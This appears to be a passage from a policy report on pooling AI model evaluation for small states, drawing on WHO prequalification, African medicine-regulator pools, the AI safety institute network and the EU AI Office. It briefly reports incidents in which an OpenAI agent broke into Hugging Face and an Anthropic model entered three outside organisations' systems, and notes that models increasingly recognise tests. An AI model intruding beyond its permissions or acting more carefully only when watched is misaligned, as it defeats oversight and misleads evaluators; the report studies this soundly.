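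The southern African pool, ZaZiBoNa, has a similar gap between the joint finding and the national decision. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia founded it in 2013. All 16 members of the Southern African Development Community now belong, though only nine are active. By October 2019 it had considered 289 products and completed its work on 203. It gave 56% of those a positive recommendation and 20% a negative one, and companies withdrew the rest, according to *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa*. The negative recommendations are some evidence that the pool didn't simply approve whatever companies sent it.

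By December 2021 ZaZiBoNa had assessed 333 dossiers, with a median of 12 months to a recommendation. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* describes this as much shorter than the national times that some members reported. Companies then lose part of this advantage. ZaZiBoNa isn't a legal authority, so it depends on its members for much of the administration, and *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices* reports that different countries send a company questions about the same product at different times. There also seems to be no published figure for how often members adopt the joint recommendation. Even in Zimbabwe, a founder and one of the most active members, ZaZiBoNa accounted for only 11% of registrations in 2017, 4% in 2018 and 11% in 2019, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*.

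The African Medicines Agency is meant to connect these regional efforts across the continent. The African Union adopted its treaty in February 2019, the month OpenAI announced GPT-2. The agency began operating in October 2025, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). Obinna (2026), in *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*, reports that 34 of the union's 55 members have now ratified the treaty. In October 2026 the agency set up seven expert committees on matters such as evaluation, inspections and laboratory testing. Countries will still make their own decisions, according to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026).

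*Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health* reports that the agency's joint reviews and inspections are still at an early or pilot stage, so it is too early to judge the agency by results. Its head, Delese Mimi Darko, writes in *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (The New Times, 2026) that manufacturers in continental pilots often had to rework submissions several times before they were complete. An AI evaluator that needed a new treaty could face a similar wait, so there is reason to start with agreements between existing institutes.

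### What the schemes don't reach

Prequalification covers only about 10% of the medicines on WHO's list of essential medicines, according to Rethink Priorities. But WHO chose products for diseases that kill many people in poor countries, and Rethink Priorities estimates that the diseases the scheme covers account for up to 48% of the world's disease burden, measured in years of healthy life lost. A regulator still has to find another way to assess most of the medicines its hospitals use.

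The founders of the East African pool had wanted to concentrate on medicines for diseases such as HIV and malaria, but they realised that companies could already have those assessed through WHO, so they invited applications for cancer and blood-pressure drugs instead. By 2017 these types of medicine made up about two-fifths of the pool's applications. AI evaluators could divide the work in the same way, with a global body testing for dangers that are the same everywhere and a regional one testing, say, chatbots for clinics in neighbouring countries.

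A shared assessment also does little for a country where no company wants to sell. Preston and colleagues point out that large manufacturers may ignore very small markets, where distributors bring in most medicines. If a small state raises its requirements, distributors may be unable or unwilling to meet them, and supply can suffer. Pooling reduces the cost of each assessment but doesn't enlarge Burundi's market, and Burundi received fewer applications than its neighbours after joint assessments. WHO's big buyers solve this problem for some medicines by combining many countries' orders, which the regional pools mostly can't do.

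A country that relies on an outside assessment still has a good deal of work to do, from checking that the product is the same one that was assessed to collecting reports of side effects. Preston and colleagues found that health authorities in small states often employ only a handful of people, and that some have no dedicated staff for medicines. The delays in Burundi suggest what happens when a country can't do this work, although slow companies may have caused some of them.

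Urli Hodges and colleagues interviewed 24 people and found that companies and other outsiders have also struggled to understand WHO's process. WHO had set targets for its speed in 2017 but hadn't published how well it met them, which made planning difficult for developers. Interviewees were also unsure how prequalification fitted with WHO's treatment guidelines. WHO is supposed to publish a guideline covering a product before listing it, but for 42% of the products studied, the guideline came later. About a quarter of the interviewees thought WHO's reliance on outside consultants could make its reviews inconsistent.

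*WHO product review process needs better clarity* (Ravelo, 2022) reports that Rogério Gaspar, WHO's director of regulation and prequalification, said the review contained misrepresentations and factual errors. He objected that the researchers had studied only 26 of 1,125 prequalified products and that in most cases their data didn't reflect how the programme worked. He also said WHO's rules bar its consultants from giving information to developers, but he accepted that poor communication was partly WHO's fault. The researchers stood by their findings and offered to correct any errors.

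Gaspar's objection to the sample is sound for the times the review reports. The researchers chose 26 products across four very different categories, from vaccines to insecticides, and they acknowledge that the numbers were too small for statistical analysis. The objection applies equally to the findings favourable to WHO, including the five-month average for national approval and the faster abridged route. It is weaker against the complaint about communication, because if experienced developers and regulatory experts don't understand a procedure, it is unclear to at least some of the people who have to use it. WHO could settle much of the argument over speed by publishing the times for all its products.

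### Does reliance weaken local skill?

A regulator that relies only on other agencies' assessments may never learn to do its own. Patent offices give some grounds for this worry. The European Patent Office has long trained examiners in poorer countries and given their offices access to its databases. Six states outside the European patent system now let companies validate European patents without a second substantive examination, and thirteen further agreements commit national or regional offices to reuse the European office's work as far as their laws allow. Each step saves labour, but an office organised around European results may find it hard to resume doing its own examinations. It may also adopt European standards for what deserves a patent. If those standards favour drug companies more than the country would have chosen, patients could wait longer for cheap generics.

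National medicines regulation in East Africa became stronger after the joint programme began in 2012. At that time, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda had semi-autonomous regulators, while Burundi, Rwanda and Zanzibar had only departments or boards within their health ministries. By 2020, Rwanda, Zanzibar and South Sudan had their own regulators. Mashingia and colleagues attribute part of this change to the programme, in which staff spent time at each other's agencies and wrote reports together. Rwanda reached WHO's maturity level 3 in December 2024, according to *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)*.

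Zimbabwe also gained from joint work. Its staff took part in WHO's own dossier assessments and inspections, which *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* credits with building the regulator's capacity. ZaZiBoNa's reviews gave them practice with harder subjects, such as active ingredients and biological medicines. Zimbabwe was one of nine African countries at level 3 by October 2025, according to *Charting a new course*, and a year later there were ten. None had become a WHO Listed Authority by October 2025, so a regulator can be competent at home and still be far from producing assessments that others rely on.

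These cases don't prove that joint work built the regulators, because donors were also paying for training and governments were passing new laws. Burundi belonged to the same pool as Rwanda throughout, and its regulator still has only 33 staff and two factory inspectors for 13 million people, while Tanzania has 92 inspectors. Joint work probably helps most where a government is also willing to hire and keep staff.

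Several regulators grew while sharing assessments, which suggests that sharing doesn't necessarily stunt local skill. But in East and southern Africa, the staff who learned were doing some of the assessing. In the Caribbean, one or two people do the review and the members receive a recommendation, which leaves the members much less to learn from. That may be a sensible choice for an island with few health officials. Preston and colleagues advise small states to rely on others for much of the technical work, and even to do without a national drug-testing laboratory, as long as they can still notice when a medicine harms their own patients.

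An AI scheme would face the same choice. If the shared evaluator only sent finished reports to thirty health ministries, those ministries would probably have, in ten years, about as many people able to test a chatbot as they have now. Bringing their staff into the testing, as Adan and colleagues want, would be slower, but it would give each ministry someone who had seen a chatbot fail and knew what to look for when its own clinics started using one.

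## What shared evaluation of AI models exists today?

No organisation prequalifies AI models as WHO prequalifies medicines such as the rifampicin tablet. A small health ministry that wanted to know whether anyone had assessed its chatbot would find no list to check and no secure website with the test reports. A network of government institutes compares ways of testing models, and a regulator in Brussels supervises the largest models on behalf of 27 countries. In two declarations from autumn 2026, governments asked for more than this.

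### A network that compares methods

Ten members launched the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and they are still its only members. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK institute (AISI), describes this change as a new focus on the science behind evaluation. AISI coordinates the network in 2026.

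The network's members discuss how to test models, sometimes run tests together, and publish what they learn. The network does not approve models, set a pass mark, or keep a list of acceptable ones.

At a meeting in San Diego in 2025, members agreed on some basic principles. An evaluator should decide what a test is for before running it, describe the method well enough for others to repeat it, and say how uncertain the results are. Members hadn't agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be, how much to publish when the details could help someone misuse a model, or how to test a whole AI system. The last question matters to the ministry because its patients would use a chatbot that adds its own instructions and safety filters to the model.

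In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. If an evaluator gives two chatbots the same patient histories, for example, the document advises marking both sets of answers by the same rules and checking the automatic marks against human judgement on a representative sample. The wording of the questions can differ if the aim is to measure each chatbot's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit the other.

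The document doesn't cover attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of whether a model makes people better at a harmful task. It also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. If a test finds that the chatbot spots 92% of emergencies, the document can help the ministry judge whether that measurement is reliable, but not whether 92% is good enough for patients. A prequalification standard has to specify what is good enough. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

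Individual members have also written about the questions left open in San Diego. The French institute's advice on testing with limited resources would suit a small ministry. It recommends starting from the decision the test will inform, asking which results would change it, and running light tests first to see whether a deeper one is worth the money.

### Three joint exercises

The network has published three joint tests. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, on three benchmarks. Other members gave input, but the report doesn't name them.

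The February 2025 exercise was more ambitious. Singapore led the multilingual part, with Japan as co-lead. The institutes prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, and Singapore ran them through two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on its own testing platform, Moonshot. An AI model scored the answers and human annotators checked the scores. Institutes generally marked and analysed the answers in the languages they knew, so Kenya handled Kiswahili and France French. Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity.

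The July 2025 exercise tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led on cybersecurity. The United States didn't take part. When Adan and colleagues looked in October 2026, fifteen months later, they found no further published exercise. At its usual pace, the UK institute would have tested around fifteen models by itself over a similar period.

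Anyone can download Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so the institutes didn't need a company's permission to test them. Using these models was a sensible way to learn to work together, but the tests therefore provide little evidence on whether a company would let ten governments examine an unreleased model at once.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues use the exercises to study how an institute can take part in a test without having much control over it, a problem any shared evaluator would face. Their framework consists of four questions about an evaluation.

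- **Power:** who controls what the evaluators test and the resources they use?
- **Access:** on what terms, and for how long, does an evaluator get those resources?
- **Adequacy:** is the test rigorous, and does it fit the place where people will use the system?
- **Independence:** can the evaluator choose, run, publish and continue its work without someone else's approval?

The paper divides power into design authority and infrastructure authority, which means control over computing, data, funding and access to the model. Suppose the ministry's doctors write the patient histories and decide which mistakes count as dangerous, while a foreign institute runs the chatbot on its own computers. The ministry then has design authority, and the institute has infrastructure authority. If the institute moves on to other work, the ministry can't repeat its own test. If the ministry had only written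 questions to fit the institute's scoring rules, even its design authority would be partial.

Combining the two parts gives four possible positions, each with an example from the paper.

| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure, at least in part | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator leads the design** | "Constrained independence": Lelapa AI, a South African company, testing its own language model | "Dependent innovation": AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages |
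| **Others lead the design** | "Execution without design": the EU AI Office in the 2025 agent exercise | "Extractive collaboration": Kenya in the same exercise |

The researchers first applied this framework to the twelve African projects. They classified four as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. They could assess the African evaluators' independence in the eight projects where those evaluators had worked on tests of actual models. They rated two of these projects as highly independent, four as partly independent, one as minimally independent and one as having no documented independence. Both highly independent projects, Sunbird AI's speech study and SAfriSenti, controlled their own design and resources.

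Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, is one of the four in the middle. The African research community Masakhane designed it, but tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, using free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published freely, but it could see only the models' outputs and would have had to stop testing if the companies had withdrawn access.

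The paper acknowledges that the link between resources and independence is partly true by definition, because its definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. A more informative result is that no project rose above partial independence through control of the design alone. There are too few cases to treat this pattern as a statistical finding, and it depends somewhat on how the researchers classified funding. They count a foundation's grant as the evaluator's own resource and a company's computing credits as only partly so, because the company can withdraw the credits at will. However, a team whose grant has run out can't repeat its tests either.

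They then coded what each member institute did in the network's three exercises, producing 29 records, ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third. Seven are blank because the pilot report names only the three leading institutes. The other 22 show which institutes led and which ran models. In the table, "other work" means tasks such as translation, analysis or test design, with no recorded model run.

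| Institutes | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Other work | Didn't take part |
| Japan | Not named | Led and ran models | Other work |
| Australia | Not named | Ran models | Ran models |
| France, South Korea and the EU AI Office | Not named | Other work | Ran models |
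| Canada and Kenya | Not named | Other work | Other work |

Institutes that led an exercise always ran models in it too, while those that didn't lead ran models in only 5 of 14 cases. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model in any exercise.

Kenya's part in the design grew between the exercises. In February 2025 its staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. By July they had written ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought risks from their region into the test. But Singapore ran those tasks on its platform and scored them with its own guides, even though Kiswahili was among the languages where automatic scoring was least reliable. Three other institutes that weren't leading that exercise also contributed substantially to its design, and all three ran models.

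National income doesn't seem to explain how countries divided the work. Canada translated prompts, marked answers, wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results, much as Kenya did for Kiswahili.

Adan and colleagues caution that the records can't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or had no alternative. Either country may have specialised by agreement. An institute may also have run tests that the published reports leave out, since the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The researchers plan to interview participants, which should settle some of these questions.

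It isn't obviously a problem that Singapore ran the models, even if Kenya had no choice, since pooling is meant to spare most members that work. Malawi's regulator doesn't repeat WHO's work either, but it receives the full assessment and can always test a tablet itself. The public record doesn't show that Kenya has any right to rerun the tests it helped write or to keep using the tools.

Besides direct access to the models and a leading role for each participant, which should include deciding how to score its own tasks, the paper sets three conditions for a joint exercise:

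- the terms of access are in writing and last for several years;
- the tasks reflect risks in the participants' own countries, and someone has checked the automatic scoring in each language;
- participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped to build.

The researchers judge that the organisers of the agent exercise didn't give Kenya direct access, and that the public record doesn't show whether they met the condition on written terms. The organisers partly met the other three of the five conditions for Kenya.

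The condition on publishing and reuse looks easiest to meet, because it mostly requires permission. It may also be among the most useful for a ministry that will never have a large testing team, since a test it can repeat on next year's chatbot would help it more than a mention in a report.

### The European Union as a regional pool

The closest thing to a working regional pool is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for all 27 EU countries. These include Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, and Malta, with just over half a million. Neither could easily make a large American developer hand over a model for testing alone, but the EU as a whole offers a market of about 450 million people.

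The Office's powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, and order the developer to fix a problem, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The UK institute has none of these powers.

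Malta and Estonia therefore leave supervision of the models to Brussels, but their national authorities remain largely responsible for enforcing the rules on high-risk systems, which are products for sensitive uses. A chatbot that tells patients whether to seek emergency care would probably be high-risk. If Malta's health ministry bought it, the AI Office would supervise the American company's model and a Maltese authority would supervise the product.

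By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU countries had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for market surveillance. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machines. Until then, the model inside the product Malta's ministry uses would be supervised, but nobody would have to check the product against those rules.

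The Office has opened a complaints channel that might help in the meantime. A firm that builds products on someone else's model can complain if the developer's technical documentation or cybersecurity doesn't meet the law's requirements. For example, a Maltese company that couldn't get a clear answer from an American developer about the developer's model could ask the Office to pursue the matter.

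### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The requests followed incidents in which an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews article, the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)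 treats the case as the first real test of the law.

It is a hard first case because both incidents began inside the companies' own tests and legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports similar doubts about how far the EU's powers extend. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. If a regulator that can demand documents found out that way, a small state outside the EU could hardly expect to hear sooner.

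On 16 November, the Office updated an advisory forum on its enforcement work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its only publicly known enforcement steps are requests for information. It doesn't seem to have announced any evaluation of a model under its new powers, although it ran cybersecurity tests in the network's 2025 exercise. It has also sought experts' advice on how to evaluate the models that pose the greatest risks (European Commission, *Call for participants*) and held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

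A small staff may be one reason for the slow start. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, about a third the size of the UK institute's technical staff. Four months is also a short time to judge a regulator.

Other regions would struggle to copy the EU's arrangement. Malta can leave this work to Brussels because it already accepts EU law and has a vote in making it, and because companies don't want to lose the European market. The Caribbean Regulatory System's members form a much smaller market and can't fine anyone on each other's behalf. Countries in a pool like theirs could share the work of reading test reports, but a large developer would have much less reason to supply the reports.

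### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with signatures from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and make verification possible.

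The request for trusted evaluation comes close to describing what a small state needs. Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Moldova and Bahrain signed, as did larger countries such as Germany, South Africa and Kenya. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, didn't. The text doesn't specify who would evaluate the models, who would pay, or whether a country would get a full report or only a summary. A government could meet the request by sharing test results with its neighbours, without recognising anyone's approval.

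The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Government.nl, 2026) agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format so that others can compare them. They also agree to create a shared repository that anyone can read. The repository could hold benchmarking tools, methods for attacking a model's safeguards, and the results of stress tests. The declaration also gives the international network a role in making methods and results more comparable and easier for countries in different regions to obtain.

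A repository like this could help the ministry quite soon, by letting it look up what other governments had found about the model inside its chatbot and borrow a test instead of commissioning one. Its usefulness would depend on what counts as sensitive. Governments could probably safely publish a finding that a model often gives wrong doses in French, but not the method that got it to explain how to make a poison. WHO handles this for medicines by giving regulators confidential files under signed undertakings, but the declaration has no equivalent for relying states. It also doesn't name a host, budget or date for the repository.

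The first published list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), included six countries. By the next day, the list had nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also had nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta.

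The companies agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise on outside testing is weaker, since they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already chooses its own evaluators could sign this without changing anything. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and the text on outside testing supports that view.

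China has backed a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Its purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI development, which could include shared testing but doesn't commit the organisation to any. If it did start testing, a small state could end up with two sets of results from groups of countries that don't fully trust each other.

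### How close these come to prequalification

WHO's scheme works because of its common standard, full evidence file, purchasing incentive and national decision. None of the AI arrangements has all four.

| | Common standard | Evidence for other states | Incentive for companies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO prequalification | Detailed, with a pass or fail | Full confidential reports, with the company's consent | Large buyers use the list | Each national regulator |
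| International network | Shared methods, no pass mark | Published reports on joint exercises | None | Nobody, as it has no approvals to act on |
| EU AI Office | Legal duties for developers | It can demand documents and access for itself | Fines and loss of the EU market | The Commission for models, member states for most high-risk products |
| September call | Requested | "Trusted evaluation" for all regions, with no details | None specified | Not stated |
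| Paris declaration | Promised | A public repository of non-sensitive findings | Mentioned, but not specified | National authorities |

The AI Office is strongest at getting developers to cooperate, which is where the others are weakest. It doesn't need a purchasing incentive, because a developer that ignores it can lose money or customers. But EU law gives the decision about a model to the Commission, so Malta, unlike Malawi, can't weigh the evidence and reach a different answer. This makes the arrangement for general-purpose models closer to recognition than to reliance.

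For a state outside the EU, the evidence file is probably the easiest part to obtain. Institutes already write test reports, and the Paris signatories have promised to publish some of them. A common standard will take longer because the network hasn't yet written guidance on how to interpret results, let alone on which results are good enough.

Countries also have little practice in accepting each other's findings on AI. The World Internet Conference report, written mainly by researchers in Beijing, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI as of August 2026, using public information. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement". Fourteen had such arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing standards and test methods.

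The 30% figure is a rough guide at best, because the indicator combines six things. One is whether a country has joined the long-standing agreements under which countries accept each other's accredited laboratories and certifiers, most of whose work is unrelated to AI. Others are joint investigations and rulings against foreign companies. A country could be willing to use British test results and still score badly because it had never taken part in a cross-border investigation. The sample is also weak evidence about small states. Its least populous country is Singapore, which has led or co-led all of the network's exercises, and only three of the 24 countries are lower-middle- or low-income.

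The report recommends that countries start with joint evaluations and exchanges of methods and only gradually explore recognising each other's results. The network has been working on the first stage since November 2024.

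## What could an AI prequalification certify, and what could a state do with it?

When WHO lists a rifampicin tablet, the tablet has a known use, and researchers can count how many patients recover and how many suffer liver damage. A general-purpose model has no fixed use. The model inside the health ministry's chatbot can also draft a contract, translate a leaflet or look for weaknesses in a computer network, and its developer can't foresee everything customers will do with it.

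### Should anyone approve frontier models?

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares frontier AI with the products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. The FDA uses what the paper calls approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A drug company runs more trials than it otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. It also has a reason to behave well after winning approval for a drug, since much of its future profit depends on drugs that the regulator hasn't approved yet. An AI company that releases a new model every few months would have a similar reason.

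Prequalification divides this method between WHO, which assesses the product, and national regulators, which can veto it. In an AI scheme, the shared evaluator would therefore have to work out how to measure a model's risks, and the relying state would have to enforce its own decision. Carpenter and Ezell think measurement and enforcement are the two biggest obstacles to approving frontier models.

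A drug regulator usually knows where to look for harm. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and large trials show how often it happens. Nobody has comparable data on how often a frontier model would help someone build a weapon, and there may be harms that nobody has thought of yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests missed the most important danger because they didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

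It is also hard to define what the regulator would be approving, because a model, unlike a drug molecule, can change after the assessment. Other firms can retrain it or add tools to it, and they may be unable to test the result properly because they often lack the developer's inside knowledge.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, argues that regulators should approve the most capable general-purpose models before they go on sale, because many products may inherit one model's faults. Developers would have to show that a model was safe enough, so regulators wouldn't have to prove that it was dangerous. For sensitive uses, the institute recommends a second approval from the agency responsible for the field, which for the chatbot would be a health regulator. It accepts that the cost of compliance could favour large companies, that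 a method designed for single-purpose medical devices may miss wider risks, and that regulators may depend too much on the industry's own experts.

Carpenter and Ezell don't regard the obstacles as permanent, because the FDA's method took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the US government inspect most medicines and remove them from sale. Regulators only began to review drugs before sale in the 1930s, and until 1962 companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked. An AI scheme could similarly start with test reports and powers to act after release, then add approvals as the tests improved. The history is less reassuring about catastrophes, since a country might not get the chance to learn from the first one.

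The United States may start blocking dangerous models sooner than that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would give the government this power. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If one of these became law, small states could rely on the American decision much as they rely on the FDA's. They would learn that a government with deep access to the model had found no reason to block it, but they would not learn whether the model gives good advice about chest pain.

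### What tests can't show

If evaluators ask a model in 200 different ways to help them make a poison and it never does, they have shown that those 200 attempts failed, but a more skilled attacker might still succeed. Scholefield, Martin and Barten observe in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, that rewording a prompt can change a model's score significantly. They cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is different from helping a novice make a weapon. The inference from failure to safety is sound only if the evaluators got the model to do its best.

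Recent models also recognise tests more often. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of this, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how carefully it behaves in ordinary use. Even without this problem, evaluations couldn't certify a system as safe, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024).

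These limits matter most for rare harms and for abilities that a model might not reveal. Bad triage advice is easier to measure because evaluators can collect plenty of emergency cases, doctors largely agree on which patients need a hospital, and there is no obvious reason to expect the chatbot to hide its mistakes. Certifying that a chatbot is good enough at triage is therefore probably more realistic than certifying that its underlying model is safe.

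Even a good triage test can leave out how patients behave. Research cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) found that most evaluations measure what text models can do and give too little attention to how people interact with them. A frightened patient might not mention the left arm pain that a written case history would include, and might not follow the advice either.

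### Three possible results for one chatbot

Suppose the local firm's chatbot tells each patient at a public clinic whether to go to a hospital at once, see a nurse that day or look after themselves at home. The shared evaluator tests it on 500 invented patient histories, of which 100 describe emergencies. The chatbot misses 4 of the emergencies and sends 60 of the other 400 patients to a hospital unnecessarily. (These figures are illustrative.) The evaluator could publish its findings in three ways.

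| Output | What the ministry would read | What it would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | The underlying model meets the shared safety standard | Whether the chatbot is any good at triage |
| Pass for a named use | The chatbot is acceptable in principle for advising adults, in English, at clinics with a nurse on duty | Whether its own clinics and patients fit that description |
| Standard report without a verdict | The chatbot missed 4 of 100 emergencies and sent 60 of 400 other patients to hospital, with the methods and examples of failures | Whether those error rates are acceptable |

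A pass mark is the easiest result to use, and it could cover dangers that are the same in every country, such as help with cyber attacks. But a busy official might take it to mean the chatbot is safe for patients, and the firm would have an incentive to encourage that reading. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

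A pass is even less informative if the standard is secret. Under a US executive order of June 2026, national security agencies are developing a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet the threshold for special handling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch mistakes. A small state told only that a model was below the threshold would have little idea what that meant.

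A pass for a named use is closest to what WHO does for the tablet. Somebody would first have to set the limits, for example that a triage chatbot may miss no more than 5% of emergencies and may send no more than 20% of other patients to a hospital. Both limits are necessary because a chatbot could avoid missing any emergencies by sending everyone to a hospital. This chatbot passes because it misses 4% of emergencies and sends 15% of other patients to a hospital.

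The chatbot passed, but its true rate of missed emergencies could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, because the test included only 100 emergencies. If the clinics see 20,000 patients a year and 200 of them have an emergency, the chatbot might miss 8, but it could also miss 2 or 20. The evaluator would need roughly 1,500 emergency histories to be reasonably confident that a chatbot with a true rate of 4% was under the 5% limit. That would be a lot of work for doctors in one country, but manageable if thirty countries shared it.

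The right limit also depends on what patients would do without the chatbot. A chatbot that misses 4% of emergencies could be worse than the nurse at the desk of a city clinic, but it could save lives in a village two hours from the nearest nurse. A single international limit would be too lax for the clinic or too strict for the village, which is a good reason to leave the final decision to each state.

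A standard report lets each state set its own limit, and it can show differences that a single pass result would hide. In a study of digital health tools, Fischer and colleagues describe an algorithm used to select patients for extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients eligible for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. A report with results for each group could have revealed the problem before a hospital bought the algorithm.

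Evaluators would have to agree on what goes into the report, though. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. These were among the most detailed reports available, yet each included useful details that the others didn't. A ministry would struggle to compare three chatbots using reports that cover different details, and it would need someone who could interpret them.

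A sensible scheme would probably publish standard reports on the main models and give passes for named uses to the few kinds of product that many ministries want to buy. It could back each pass with a full report, as WHO already does for its verdicts on medicines. A general pass mark for a model seems the least useful of the three outputs and the hardest to justify with current tests.

### A proposal for HIV self-testing tools

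Apart from WHO's pilot for chest X-ray software, the closest precedent for the ministry's chatbot is a proposal about digital tools for HIV self-testing. People who test themselves at home miss the counselling and follow-up that a clinic would provide. Apps and messaging services can explain the test, record the result and direct the person to a clinic. *Should Digital Interventions for HIV Self-Testing Be Regulated with World Health Organization Prequalification?* (Fischer, Lalla-Edward and colleagues, 2025) asks whether WHO could assess these tools. It is an opinion article, and three of its six authors own shares in a company that makes such tools.

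There is good evidence that national regulation is lacking. Of 15 countries in a surgeons' organisation for East, Central and Southern Africa, 7 had no process for regulating medical devices, 7 were developing one, and only South Africa had an established process, which didn't yet require approval for software. A ministry in the region could wait years for its own regulator to assess a health chatbot.

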